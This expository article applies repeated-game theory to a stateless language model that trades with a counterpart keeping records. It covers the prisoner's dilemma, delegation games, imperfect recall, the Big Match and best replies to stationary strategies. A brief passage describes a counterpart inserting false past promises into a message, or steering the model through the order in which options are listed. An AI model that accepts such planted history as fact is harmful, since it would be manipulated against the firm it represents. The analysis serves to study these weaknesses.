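# Repeated games between a model that cannot see past rounds and a counterpart that keeps records

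## Background: repeated games and a model that starts afresh each time

A manufacturer buys packaging from the same supplier every working day. Its purchasing agent, which may be a program or a person, records the price quoted, the grade promised and what arrived for every order. The supplier uses a language model to answer enquiries and accept orders. The model receives only the supplier's standing instructions and that day's message, so even after two hundred orders it treats each message as a first enquiry.

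Game theorists study dealings of this kind as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice each round and can base their decisions on earlier rounds. The classic explanations of how self-interested players come to cooperate assume that both can look back, but in the packaging trade only the buyer can. It is not obvious what each side should then do, or whether the buyer's records help it exploit the seller or give both sides a reason to deal honestly.

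Trade of this sort is already under way. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reported in July that AI agents were negotiating supplier contracts. The AI developer Anthropic ran *Project Deal*, a one-week classified-ads marketplace for employees in its San Francisco office, to study trading in which AI agents represent both parties.

The stage game is the single-round game that the players repeat, and the history is the list of both players' moves in all earlier rounds. An instance is one run of the model, which plays one round and carries nothing over to the next. Every instance runs the same model under the same instructions, so all instances follow the same rule. This rule, the stateless policy, maps the current input to a move or to a probability for each possible move. The record-keeper is the counterpart, which observes and stores every round. A game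 has one-sided monitoring when only one of the two players can base its moves on the history.

### Two stage games

In the prisoner's dilemma each side either cooperates or defects, without seeing the other's choice. The supplier's model might cooperate by sending the promised grade and defect by sending a cheaper one; the buyer might cooperate by paying in full and defect by inventing a complaint and holding back part of the price. The payoffs, with the model's first, are:

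| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Model defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does. It gets 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. In a single round, both therefore defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. The model's payoff here means what its moves earn for the firm that deploys it, so the calculation doesn't depend on whether a model wants anything.

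Often only one side has anything to gain by cheating. A buyer who pays in advance can place an order or stay away, and has no third option. The delegation game describes this case. The model honours the deal or cheats, and the counterpart engages or declines:

| | Counterpart engages | Counterpart declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Model honours** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Model cheats** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the buyer engages, the model earns 3 by cheating and only 2 by honouring the deal. A buyer who foresees this declines, because getting 0 is better than being cheated and getting −1. The trade therefore never happens in a single round.

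Both games go badly when played once, but for different reasons. A best reply is a strategy that earns a player the most against a given strategy of the other side. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, the counterpart's best reply is to defect, even against a partner certain to cooperate. In the delegation game, its best reply to an honest model is to engage, so its only concern is whether the model is honest. This difference matters a good deal when one player has no history to go on.

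### What repetition adds when both players remember

To add up payoffs over many rounds, we use a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, which is the weight of the next round relative to this one. A payoff of 3 is worth 3δ today if it comes in the next round, 3δ² if it comes in the round after that, and so on. A payoff of x in every round is worth x + δx + δ²x + … = x/(1 − δ).

One can read δ as impatience or as the probability that another round follows. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the second reading in *The Memory Curse*, where language models played repeated games against each other. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.99, up to a limit of 500 rounds, and the models' instructions included this probability. Without a limit, a game that continues with probability δ lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is 2 rounds for δ = 1/2 and 100 for δ = 0.99.

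If both players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma follow grim trigger, each cooperates until the other defects once, then defects forever. A player considering defection compares the total payoff from continued cooperation with the total from defecting now and facing defection in every later round.

Keep cooperating: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

Defect now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sums by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. A defector gains 2 today (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). When δ = 1/2, all later rounds together count as much as the current one, so the gain and the loss cancel. At the experiments' δ of 0.99, the sums are 300 for cooperating and 104 for defecting. Delaying the defection does not help, because the same comparison applies in every round. The punishment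 is also believable. Against a partner who will defect forever, defecting earns 1 a round and cooperating earns 0, so the punisher loses nothing by carrying out the threat.

Grim trigger is only the simplest strategy that does this. The folk theorem, which Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in a general form in 1986, shows that sufficiently patient players can use such threats to sustain a very wide range of outcomes. These outcomes include mutual defection in every round, so repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

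Language models can play nearly this way. *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-4 always defected after a single defection by its opponent. GPT-4 could do this only because the experimenters gave it the earlier moves. A player using grim trigger must check in every round whether the other has ever defected, which requires the history. Without it, a player can only use a stationary strategy, choosing each move with the same probability in every round.

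### How a deployed model comes to have no past

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to compute how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Training sets the weights, and answering a message does not change them. An earlier round can therefore influence a later answer only if someone retrains the model on that round or includes it in the prompt, the text from which the model computes its answer.

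The first route is mostly unavailable for business customers. Anthropic's *API and data retention* rules out training on retained data without the customer's express permission, and OpenAI trains on API data only if the customer opts in. Even with consent, the data would shape some later version of the model, not the instance that answers tomorrow's order.

The prompt is the only remaining way for earlier rounds to reach the model. A firm's software sends text to a model and receives its answer through an interface called an API. The API described in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* is stateless by default, so the developer sends the full conversation again with each request. OpenAI likewise calls each text generation request "independent and stateless". A conversation that looks continuous to a user is therefore a series of separate computations, each starting from a transcript that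 the firm's software has just resent. The packaging supplier's software opens a new conversation for every order and sends only the new message, so the model receives none of the messages from earlier orders.

Because this kind of model retains nothing between calls, whoever runs it chooses how much history it sees, and researchers use this to vary its memory. Hishiki and colleagues had a hundred agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, move around a two-dimensional plane and play the prisoner's dilemma with nearby agents. At every step, they inserted the last zero, one, two or three encounters with each opponent into the prompt as text. Even with zero past encounters, the prompt listed each neighbour's current move, so these agents always saw slightly more than the packaging model does. Liu and colleagues varied the visible history from zero to 80 rounds. A record of a single round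 is enough to allow a simple kind of reciprocity.

The inserted past may be false. Anthropic tells developers that they can write the earlier replies in a transcript themselves, so those replies need not come from its model, Claude. A counterpart can try something similar from outside by claiming in today's message that the seller promised a 20% discount yesterday. An instance without records cannot check whether that claim is accurate. It can apply a general rule about such claims, and that rule is then part of the stateless policy.

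### What the model sees and what others store

Although the model has no memory, others on its side may have a record of past rounds. We therefore need to distinguish the instance, the provider that runs the model, the firm that deploys it, and the counterpart.

Providers often store a lot of conversation data. Anthropic does not by default retain the content of conversations sent through its API, but it keeps them for 30 days for certain models, including Claude Fable 5.2. If its safety systems flag an exchange, it may keep that exchange for up to two years. OpenAI distinguishes abuse-monitoring logs, which it normally keeps for up to 30 days, from application state, the data that some features need to work. Google's *Interactions API*, which the company recommends for all new projects, stores data by default for 55 days for paying customers and one day on the free tier.

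Stored exchanges do not enter a prompt automatically. Google may hold yesterday's exchange for weeks, but today's call includes it only if the developer's software sends the earlier interaction's identifier or resends the text. A provider can therefore have a complete record of a trading relationship while every model instance in it starts without that history.

The deploying firm usually has the most complete records, including its order book, delivery notes and customer correspondence. It decides how much of this history to put in the prompt, and leaving it out costs the least and takes no work. OpenAI charges for all the earlier input in a chain of responses each time the chain grows, even when its own servers supply the history. If every order adds the same amount of text, a supplier that shows its model the whole history at each of 200 orders pays to process 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100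 orders' worth of text, while a supplier that shows only the current order pays for 200. Discounts for text that the provider has recently processed reduce the difference, and a short summary would reduce it much further.

None of these arrangements covers the counterpart's records. The counterpart needs only to save the messages it sent and the answers it got, and a provider's deletion schedule does not affect that copy. Monitoring is therefore one-sided whenever the counterpart consults its records and the deploying firm does not give its own to the model, even if the model's side has kept everything.

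### Which deployments still start blank

As of December 2026, whether a model starts afresh by default depends on the kind of product. Most interfaces on which firms build their own software start blank and offer continuity as an option. Anthropic's message threads, a beta feature, keep a conversation on its servers, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request, too soon for a buyer who returns the next morning. OpenAI lets developers link a request to the previous response or attach it to a conversation object that can continue across sessions and devices.

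Ready-made agents are in between. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each session of its Managed Agents, a framework for long-running tasks, starts with a fresh context by default, and whatever the agent had built up is lost when the session ends. To keep information between sessions, a developer can attach a memory store, a folder of text documents that the agent reads and edits with its file tools. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* announced the feature as a public beta. Anthropic suggests, among other arrangements, a separate store for each end user, which would give the packaging supplier's model a file on each customer. The developer has to attach the store when creating the session, and if access is read-only, the model can consult the file but cannot add to it for later sessions.

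Most consumer chat products now keep memory across conversations. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists memory as on by default for all personal plans. It is also on by default for each member in most organisations created since 31 October 2026, while members of older organisations have to switch it on. If a user turns memory off before the first message of a chat, Claude neither uses what it has saved nor searches earlier conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps when memory is enabled. Its temporary chats create no memories, but they may use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" at the start.

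This consumer memory tells the model about the account holder it is working for. It would not help the packaging supplier, whose model answers an outsider through an API, but it could well help the buyer. A purchasing manager who drafts each day's enquiry in a chat app with memory switched on is using a language model on the side that keeps records, possibly the same model that answers for the supplier without any record.

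## What a player without history can and cannot do

Suppose the buyer sends the packaging supplier the same enquiry every morning. The supplier's model then receives identical text on day 1 and day 200, whatever has happened in between. In game theory, an information set is a group of decision points that a player cannot tell apart, so the player's strategy must be the same at all of them. Every round falls in one information set for the supplier's model. A player with complete records can tell all histories apart, so each history is its own information set.

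Write h for a history. A player with memory chooses a function σ that gives the probabilities of its moves after each h. A stateless player must satisfy

σ(h) = σ(h′) for any two histories h and h′, even if one is longer than the other.

A player without history therefore has one set of probabilities for its moves. In the prisoner's dilemma this is the probability p of cooperating, and in the delegation game it is the probability of honouring the deal. If enquiries differ in ways unrelated to past play, such as order size, the player can use a different p for different enquiries, but p cannot depend on what either side did before.

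In a three-round prisoner's dilemma, a stateless player has only two plans that involve no chance, which are to always cooperate or always defect. A player with full memory can face 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 different histories. With two possible moves after each, it has 2²¹, or about two million, such plans.

Two hundred separate instances can be treated as one player. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, recount a fitting interpretation from 1957, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose many agents share the same interests and act at different times. The agents' instructions together make up the organisation's strategy. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, apply the idea to software. When users run copies of one program in many places, it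 can be useful to treat all the copies as a single forgetful agent.

### Why familiar strategies are unavailable

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's previous move. It needs p = 1 after the other side has cooperated and p = 0 after it has defected. Under a stateless policy, however,

P(cooperate today | other cooperated yesterday) = P(cooperate today | other defected yesterday) = p.

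Grim trigger fails for the same reason. If the model's probability of cooperating, p, is 1, it never punishes. If p is 0, it never cooperates. With any value in between, it defects as often after the counterpart cooperates as after the counterpart defects.

A player can take turns without responding to the other side's moves, but it has to know whose turn it is. If the two sides of the prisoner's dilemma alternate, one cooperating while the other defects, each gets 0 and 5 in turn and averages 2.5. A stateless model can cooperate with probability p = 1/2, but it will make the wrong move as often as the right one. Against a counterpart that alternates, all four outcomes are equally common, and each side averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

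### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

Several other kinds of player also lack something that the classic theory assumes.

| | Sees the other side's past moves | Sees its own side's past moves | Knows the round number | Has a stake in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stateless** | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Blind** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Bounded recall** | Last k rounds | Last k rounds | Not once k rounds have passed | Yes |
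| **Short-lived but informed** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A blind player ignores or cannot see what the other side does. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (Grand-Clément and Vieille, 2025) defines a blind strategy as one that does not depend on the opponent's past actions, though it may depend on the player's own. Such a player can take turns, or cooperate for ten rounds and then defect, but it cannot reward or punish the opponent for what it did.

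Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, define a strategy with recall of length k as one that depends only on the other player's last k moves. A strategy with recall of length zero takes the same action in every round, like a stateless policy that doesn't randomise. Tit-for-tat becomes possible with k = 1. Grim trigger remains impossible for any finite k, because after k cooperative moves in a row the player can no longer see an earlier defection. A player that also sees its own last move can play grim trigger by cooperating only if both players cooperated in the previous round. If the counterpart defects once, the player defects in the next round, and each of its own defections then makes it defect again in the following round, so it never returns to cooperation.

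The short-lived but informed player is like a tourist who reads every review of a restaurant before deciding whether to eat there, and who will never return. The tourist can punish past bad service by staying away, but has no future visits to protect. The packaging supplier earns money in every round, so it does have a future to protect, but the instance acting for it cannot see the past. If the supplier put its whole order book in the prompt, each instance would be informed but would still play only once. Whether it then acted like the tourist would depend on whether it was instructed to weigh the supplier's later earnings.

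### Losing count

A player has imperfect recall if it forgets something it once knew, including its own moves. The stateless model has an extreme form of this. Piccione and Rubinstein call a player absentminded if it can meet the same information set twice in one play. Such a player forgets how many times it has acted as well as what it did. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure the degree of absentmindedness by the largest number of decision points on one path of play that share an information set. Over 200 identical enquiries, the supplier's model has degree 200.

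The same paper has an example of forgetting without absentmindedness. A footballer taking a penalty picks a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, and scores only if both choices agree and the goalkeeper dives the other way. When making the second choice, the player has forgotten which side they picked first but knows that this is the second choice.

### Drawing in every call or once for all

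A stateless policy can choose at random, and its payoff can depend on when the random draw happens. Suppose a haulier and a warehouse each ask the supplier's model, in identical words, whether to use the north or the south gate today. A thief who knows the policy, but not the result of any draw, waits at one of the gates. The delivery succeeds, with a payoff of 1, if both answers name the same gate and the thief is at the other.

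If the model always answers "north", the thief waits there and the payoff is 0. If each call draws separately and says "north" with probability p, the delivery succeeds with probability (1 − p)² when the thief waits at the north gate and p² when the thief waits at the south gate. The supplier can then guarantee at most 1/4, by setting p = 1/2. If the supplier tosses one coin in the morning and both calls follow it, the answers always agree and the thief guesses wrong half the time, so the guarantee is 1/2. With five callers, the single toss still guarantees 1/2, but separate draws guarantee only (1/2)⁵ = 1/32.

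Game theorists call a single draw over complete plans a mixed strategy, and fresh draws at each decision a behavioural strategy. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that reaches each point of the game with the same probability, as *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) states the result. In the example of the gates, if the second call could see the first answer, the first could draw at random and the second could repeat it, which would have the same effect as the morning coin. Without that record, the calls need a shared draw from somewhere else. Tewolde and colleagues leave mixed strategies out of their analysis of forgetful players because sharing a draw would itself be a form of memory.

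Separate draws are sometimes better than a shared one. If there were no thief and the supplier wanted its two callers at different gates to avoid a queue, a single draw that both callers followed would always send them to the same gate. Two separate coin tosses would send them to different gates half the time. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a lone decision maker can gain from randomising at each decision only if it is absentminded. Their best-known example is a driver who cannot tell one motorway exit from the next.

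The supplier can make a single draw for the whole game by writing its result into the model's standing instructions, but a counterpart that keeps records can learn the result once the model acts on it. For example, if the supplier tosses one coin to decide whether its model will always cooperate or always defect, the counterpart knows the result after one round. With a separate draw each round, the counterpart can learn the odds but never the next move in advance.

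### Whether language models can draw at random

All this assumes that an instance can choose an action with a set probability, such as 1/3. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, asked six models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, starting a fresh conversation for each decision. Without a source of random numbers, the models mostly did not mix. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned before answering, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the likelier letter every time, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. With a random-number tool, Haiku's average error across the stated probabilities fell from 16.8 to 2.1 percentage points. Perfect draws would have given an error of about 2.5 points in a sample of that size.

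Foster also let the models see their own earlier choices, which changed them from stateless players into blind ones. When told to choose each letter with probability 1/2, five of the six models mostly alternated instead of drawing independently, switching letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-decision sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while independent draws would produce about 12 such sequences.

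An even split can also hide a predictable rule. In one version of a guessing game that Foster used, Gemma 4 picked whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Its overall split was close to half and half only because Foster varied the order. A counterpart that writes the message could control that order, and therefore the model's choice. If a stateless policy is meant to randomize between actions, the deploying firm should give the model a random-number tool and tell the model to use it.

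### Date stamps, names, transcripts and prices

Besides the question itself, real prompts include some information about the past. A player is stateless in the strict sense if it would receive the same input whatever the history. Otherwise it has some memory, wherever that memory is kept.

**A date stamp** makes the model's input depend on how many rounds have passed, but not on what happened in them. The policy can then have a separate p for each day, which makes taking turns possible and removes absentmindedness. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger remain impossible. A date also solves the problem of the gates. The supplier can toss a coin for every day of the year and put the results in the model's private instructions. All calls on the same day then get the same answer, and an outsider who has logged every earlier answer still can't predict tomorrow's.

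The counterpart's name is the same after every history, so a policy that relies on the name alone can treat two buyers differently but cannot change how it treats a buyer who breaks a promise. The policy can do this if someone at the supplier keeps a list of buyers who have cheated and puts it in the instructions. The name and the list together are enough for grim trigger, and the list needs one bit per buyer.

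A player's recall depends on how much of the earlier rounds reaches the model in each new round. If 200 orders arrive in one conversation and the software resends the whole conversation each time, the player has full recall of those rounds but cannot see other conversations.

A model given the complete transcript still lacks the private memory that game theory assumes, because the other side can read the transcript too. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model working only from the public conversation cannot hold a secret choice and answer consistently with it. Suppose two words both fit everything said so far, and the next question has a different correct answer for each. The model's input is the same whichever word it "chose", so its probability of giving each answer is also the same, and those probabilities cannot be right for both words. A model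 therefore needs private storage to keep a randomly chosen secret over several turns. In the paper's experiments, models stuck to their secrets far better when they had a private working memory that they updated each turn.

**A file or price that past rounds have altered** is memory, even if nobody intended it to be. Suppose the supplier's software adds a surcharge to a buyer's price list after a disputed payment and never removes it. A policy of sending the good grade at the normal price and the cheap grade at the surcharged price is then grim trigger, although no instance remembers the dispute. Piccione and Rubinstein assume the player has no such outside aids. A policy can do less with a vaguer trace, such as low stock, which may show that someone ordered heavily last week but not who.

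*Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (Wang, 2026) shows how much a model can do without memory when its environment preserves the effects of earlier moves. The environment was a grid of 81 units, each with one of three roles, and the goal was an arrangement in which no neighbours shared a role. Each update was decided by a fresh query that showed the model only the unit's own role and its neighbours' roles. Given a die whose odds it could set, Claude Opus 5.5 removed every conflict by round 22 from one starting arrangement and by round 34 from another. The other three models tested on the grid got stuck with 17 to 22 conflicts, because they almost never rolled the die to leave a position where any single change would make things worse.

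### When having no history costs nothing

In some games a player loses nothing by being unable to see past rounds. *The Big Match with a Clock and a Bit of Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2018) begins with the game of Odd and Even, in which one player hides some pebbles and the other guesses whether the number is odd or even. The guesser takes a point from the hider if the guess is right and gives the hider a point if it is wrong, so the game is zero-sum.

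A hider who picks odd or even with probability 1/2 in every round has an average payoff of 0 whatever the guesser does. Records of past rounds don't help the guesser, because each pick is independent of the earlier ones. Remembering those rounds would not let the hider guarantee a higher payoff either, because a guesser who chooses by tossing a fair coin keeps the average at 0.

The result depends on the player using the right odds and real randomness. In a variant of this game, Foster offered the six models a random-number tool and let them decide whether to use it. Against four of them, an opponent who knew their habits could still earn about 4 to 14 percent more than its equilibrium payoff, the amount it would get if both sides played correctly. Foster found no clear gain against Haiku and Luna, which used the tool for most decisions.

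### The Big Match

The Big Match changes one rule of Odd and Even and makes memory necessary. The hider now hides either one pebble or two, and again loses a point if the guesser is right and wins one if the guesser is wrong. Play continues as long as the hider hides two. The first time the hider hides one, the result of that round repeats forever. The hider wants a good average score in every sufficiently long game, without knowing how long the game will last.

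Suppose a stateless hider stops, by hiding one pebble, with probability q in each round. If q = 0, the guesser says "two" every time and always wins. If q is above 0, the guesser says "one" every time. The hider wins a point in each round until it stops, which takes (1 − q)/q rounds on average, and then loses a point in every round that follows. With q = 1/100, it wins about 99 points before it stops, but its average then falls towards −1, the worst possible result.

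Knowing the round number lets the hider use a different q in each round, but this does not help. A guesser who knows the hider's strategy can calculate the chance of stopping that remains after any round. The guesser says "one" until that chance is below a small ε, and "two" from then on. If the hider stops before the switch, it freezes a loss. If it has not stopped by then, it almost certainly never will, and it loses every later round. Its long-run average is therefore at most −1 + 2ε. The guesser does not need a log to do this.

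The hider could break even on average if it knew the length of the game. The rule, from Hansen and colleagues, is to stop with probability 1/(k + 1) when k rounds are left. In a two-round game, the hider therefore stops in the first round with probability 1/3. If the guesser says "one", the hider has a 1/3 chance of losing 2 points and a 2/3 chance of winning 1 point and then averaging 0 in the last round, for an expected total of 0. If the guesser says "two", the signs reverse and the expected total is again 0.

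Knowing the discount factor δ is also enough, and the hider then needs no clock. Grand-Clément and Vieille give the stopping probability as (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is 1/101 when δ = 0.99. Against a guesser who says "one", each round then has a 1/101 chance of locking in a loss worth 100 points and a 100/101 chance of winning 1 point, so the expected gain is zero. A stateless policy can therefore play the Big Match optimally for any one δ, but no single stateless policy works for every long game.

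To do that, the hider must react to the guesses. David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found a way in 1968, and *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2019) presents a version of it. The hider keeps a running count d of how many more times the guesser has said "one" than "two", and stops with probability 1/(d + M + 1)², where M is a large fixed number. The hider is therefore more likely to stop after frequent guesses of "two", when stopping is to its advantage. The drawback is that d can grow without limit.

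Hansen and colleagues proved that a hider with a clock and two memory states can get as close to 0 as it likes. Their strategy divides the game into longer and longer blocks. For each block, the hider randomly picks a round in which it might stop, or sometimes no round at all. It starts each block in the "may stop" state and checks a few randomly chosen guesses. If any of them is "one", it switches to "carry on" until the block ends. Without this one bit of memory, the hider can guarantee only the worst possible result.

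The hider must keep that bit secret from the guesser. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2025) showed that if the guesser can see the hider's memory, no finite number of memory states guarantees the hider anything worth having, even with a clock. The hider must also use chance in updating the memory, because a guesser who knows a fixed update rule and has logged the game can work out what the memory contains. For a language model playing this game against a record-keeper, a one-bit note in the shared conversation would be useless, but the same bit in the deploying firm's private file, with random updates, would be almost as good as a full history.

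## The record-keeper's best reply, and why the prisoner's dilemma ends in mutual defection

Suppose the packaging supplier's model sends the promised grade with probability 0.8 every day, and the buyer has worked this out from its log. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, paying in full earns the buyer an average of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4, and inventing a complaint earns 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. If the model remembered past rounds, the buyer would have to weigh the extra 1.8 against worse treatment later. But this model will send the promised grade with probability 0.8 tomorrow whatever the buyer does today, so the buyer can take the extra 1.8 without losing anything later.

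### One round at a time

The same reasoning works in any repeated game against a stationary strategy. Let v be the record-keeper's highest expected payoff in a single round against the model's odds. In the example, v is 4.2.

1. The model's odds are the same after every history. Whatever has happened so far, the record-keeper can therefore expect at most v from the current round.
2. Its expected total is at most v + δv + δ²v + … = v/(1 − δ).
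3. If it repeats the move that earns v in a single round, it gets exactly v/(1 − δ), so no other strategy can do better.

A stationary strategy thus always has a stationary best reply that needs no randomness. Zhu and Lin (2025) prove this in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* for games in which the players' moves can change the situation they face next, as in the Big Match. The replying player has to consider where its move will lead, but it can ignore how the current situation came about.

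The argument requires only that the record-keeper cannot influence the model's odds, which may vary. If the model sees a date stamp and uses a different probability each day, the record-keeper still treats each day separately, although its best move may change with the date. A blind player's odds can also depend on its own earlier moves, and then a log helps to predict its next move, as it would with the models that Foster saw alternating. If a model in the delegation game alternated strictly between honouring and cheating, the buyer would engage every other day.

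### Mutual defection at every discount factor

In the prisoner's dilemma, a record-keeper facing a model that cooperates with probability p earns 3p by cooperating and 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + p, which is at least 1 for every p. Cooperating after any history that occurs gives up this amount and gains nothing later, so every best reply defects after every such history. The record-keeper doesn't need to know p to choose its action, so its log doesn't help it here.

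Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching to another strategy available to it. In any equilibrium of this game the record-keeper defects in every round, so a model that cooperates with probability p averages 1 − p. Always defecting would guarantee the model at least 1 a round, whatever the record-keeper did. An equilibrium therefore requires p = 0, which means both players defect in every round and get 1 each. Zhu and Lin point out that mutual defection is the only equilibrium when both players are stationary. By the argument above, the same is true when only one of them is.

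The record-keeper's best reply to a stateless model does not depend on the discount factor δ. Two players that remember past rounds and use grim trigger can sustain cooperation if δ ≥ 1/2. But a player that defects against a stateless model that always cooperates gains 2 now and loses nothing later, whatever the value of δ. At δ = 0.99, two players with memories can earn 300 each, while a stateless model and a record-keeper earn 100 each. If the model cooperated regardless, it would get 0 and the record-keeper would get 500.

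The record-keeper's temptation to defect makes cooperation impossible. Suppose the buyer played grim trigger and the supplier chose its model's policy in response. With δ above 1/2, the supplier would earn most by having its model always cooperate, so the buyer's threat would work. But once the model always cooperates, the buyer can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 a round by defecting, and the model cannot punish it. The buyer has no such temptation in the delegation game.

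Wang and Lin (2019), in *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, reached the same result by computer. They wrote down the long-run payoffs of strategies that look back one round, and used the program Z3 to check whether any probabilities could violate a proposed theorem. One of their theorems covers players that might make either move after any outcome. Always defecting is the best reply to such a player if getting a higher payoff in one round never makes the player more likely to cooperate in the next. A player that ignores the last round meets this condition because its probability of cooperating never changes.

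Wang and Lin connect this with the standard argument that rational players defect throughout a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Both will defect in the last round whatever happened before, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Wang and Lin think this argument relies on the unstated assumption that earlier outcomes do not affect later moves. That seems slightly unfair, since the argument derives this independence round by round, starting from the end. With a stateless model, the independence needs no derivation, and cooperation fails even if the game has no last round.

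### How much memory a best reply needs

The result for stationary strategies is the simplest case of a theorem by Levínský, Neyman and Zelený, in *Should I Remember More Than You?* (2020). They describe a limited player by the histories it can tell apart. A factor φ sorts all histories into classes, and the probabilities with which the player chooses its actions can depend only on the class. A stateless player has a single class. A player that recalls only the last round of the prisoner's dilemma has five, one for each of the four outcomes and one for the start of the game.

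A factor is recursive if the old class and the moves of the latest round always determine the new class. A player with a recursive factor can update its view of the past by storing only the current class. By the theorem, if φ is recursive, any strategy based on φ has a best reply that is also based on φ and uses no randomness. If φ has only one class, such a reply repeats one move forever.

To prove the theorem, Levínský and colleagues turn the game into a decision problem for one player. The situation this player faces includes the other side's current label, and each move earns a payoff and leads to a new label with known odds. Earlier results show that such problems have an optimal rule that depends only on the current situation. If the game never changes, that situation is just the label.

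When the other side does remember something, the record-keeper no longer does best by maximising each round separately. Wang and Lin consider an opponent that cooperates with probability 0.1 if the other player has defected twice in a row, and with probability 0.9 otherwise. Against it, always defecting earns 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 a round, and always cooperating earns 2.7. The best reply is to alternate between cooperating and defecting, which never triggers the punishment. This earns 2.7 in the cooperating rounds and 4.6 in the defecting rounds, or 3.65 on average. To alternate, the player needs to remember only its own last move.

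Not every summary of the past is recursive. In *Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity*, LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues (2026) give the example of a player that knows only how often the other side cooperated in the last two rounds. Suppose the count is one and the other side now cooperates. The new count is two if the earlier cooperation came in the more recent round, and one if it came in the round before that. The old count does not show which round it was, so the new count cannot be worked out from the old one and the latest move. Of about ten billion ways to sort two-round histories of the prisoner's dilemma into classes, only 78,721 are recursive.

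Levínský and colleagues show with a small game that the theorem can fail without this property. A customer picks 1 or 2 in each round, and a shop pays it a bonus of 1 in two cases only:

- in round 2, if the customer picked 1 in round 1;
- in round 4, if the customer picked 2 in round 3.

The shop's factor has two classes, "bonus due" and "no bonus due". A customer with full records picks 1 in round 1 and 2 in round 3, and earns δ + δ³, or about 1.96 at δ = 0.99. A customer that sees only the shop's two classes cannot tell round 1 from round 3, because no bonus is due in either, so it must pick 1 with the same probability x in both. It earns δx + δ³(1 − x), which is at most 0.99. The factor is not recursive, because picking 1 when no bonus is due leads to a bonus after round 1 but not after round 3. Adding the round number to the label would make the factor recursive.

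### The same payoffs with less memory

The theorem about best replies does not cover a record-keeper that uses its memory for some other purpose, such as hurting the model or forcing a particular split of the payoffs. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) shows that a longer memory gives no advantage for these purposes in long games without discounting. If one player has a short memory, then for any long-memory strategy of the other player, some short-memory strategy produces the same average payoffs for both.

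The proof averages over the older rounds that only the long-memory player remembers. The short-memory player's move depends only on the recent history that both players remember. Given that recent history, the older rounds affect only the probability of the long-memory player's move. A player that ignored the older rounds and cooperated with the average probability for that recent history would therefore produce each outcome as often as the long-memory player does.

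A stateless model shares no history with the buyer, so only the overall frequency of cooperation matters. Suppose the model cooperates with probability 0.8 and the buyer plays tit-for-tat. The buyer copies the model's previous move, so it also cooperates in 80 percent of rounds, but its move is independent of the model's current one. Both players cooperate in 64 percent of rounds, each is the lone defector in 16 percent, and both defect in 4 percent. Each side averages 0.64 × 3 + 0.16 × 5 + 0.04 × 1 = 2.76. Both would average the same if the buyer cooperated at random with probability 0.8. The buyer would average 4.2 by always defecting.

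Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, noted that the averaging argument requires the longer memory to be short compared with the length of the game. LaPorte and colleagues removed this limit for games with discounting. In their theorem, one player has a recursive factor that covers a fixed number of recent rounds, and the other may use any strategy, even one that depends on every past round. The second player can replace that strategy with one based on the first player's factor without changing either player's discounted payoff, and the same replacement works for every payoff table.

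In the example, tit-for-tat always cooperates in round 1, so at δ = 0.99 its exact substitute cooperates with probability 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.802, slightly more than 0.8. The substitute matches tit-for-tat over the whole game, but not necessarily from a later point. Just after the model has defected, the rest of tit-for-tat's play is worth the same as cooperating with probability 0.792.

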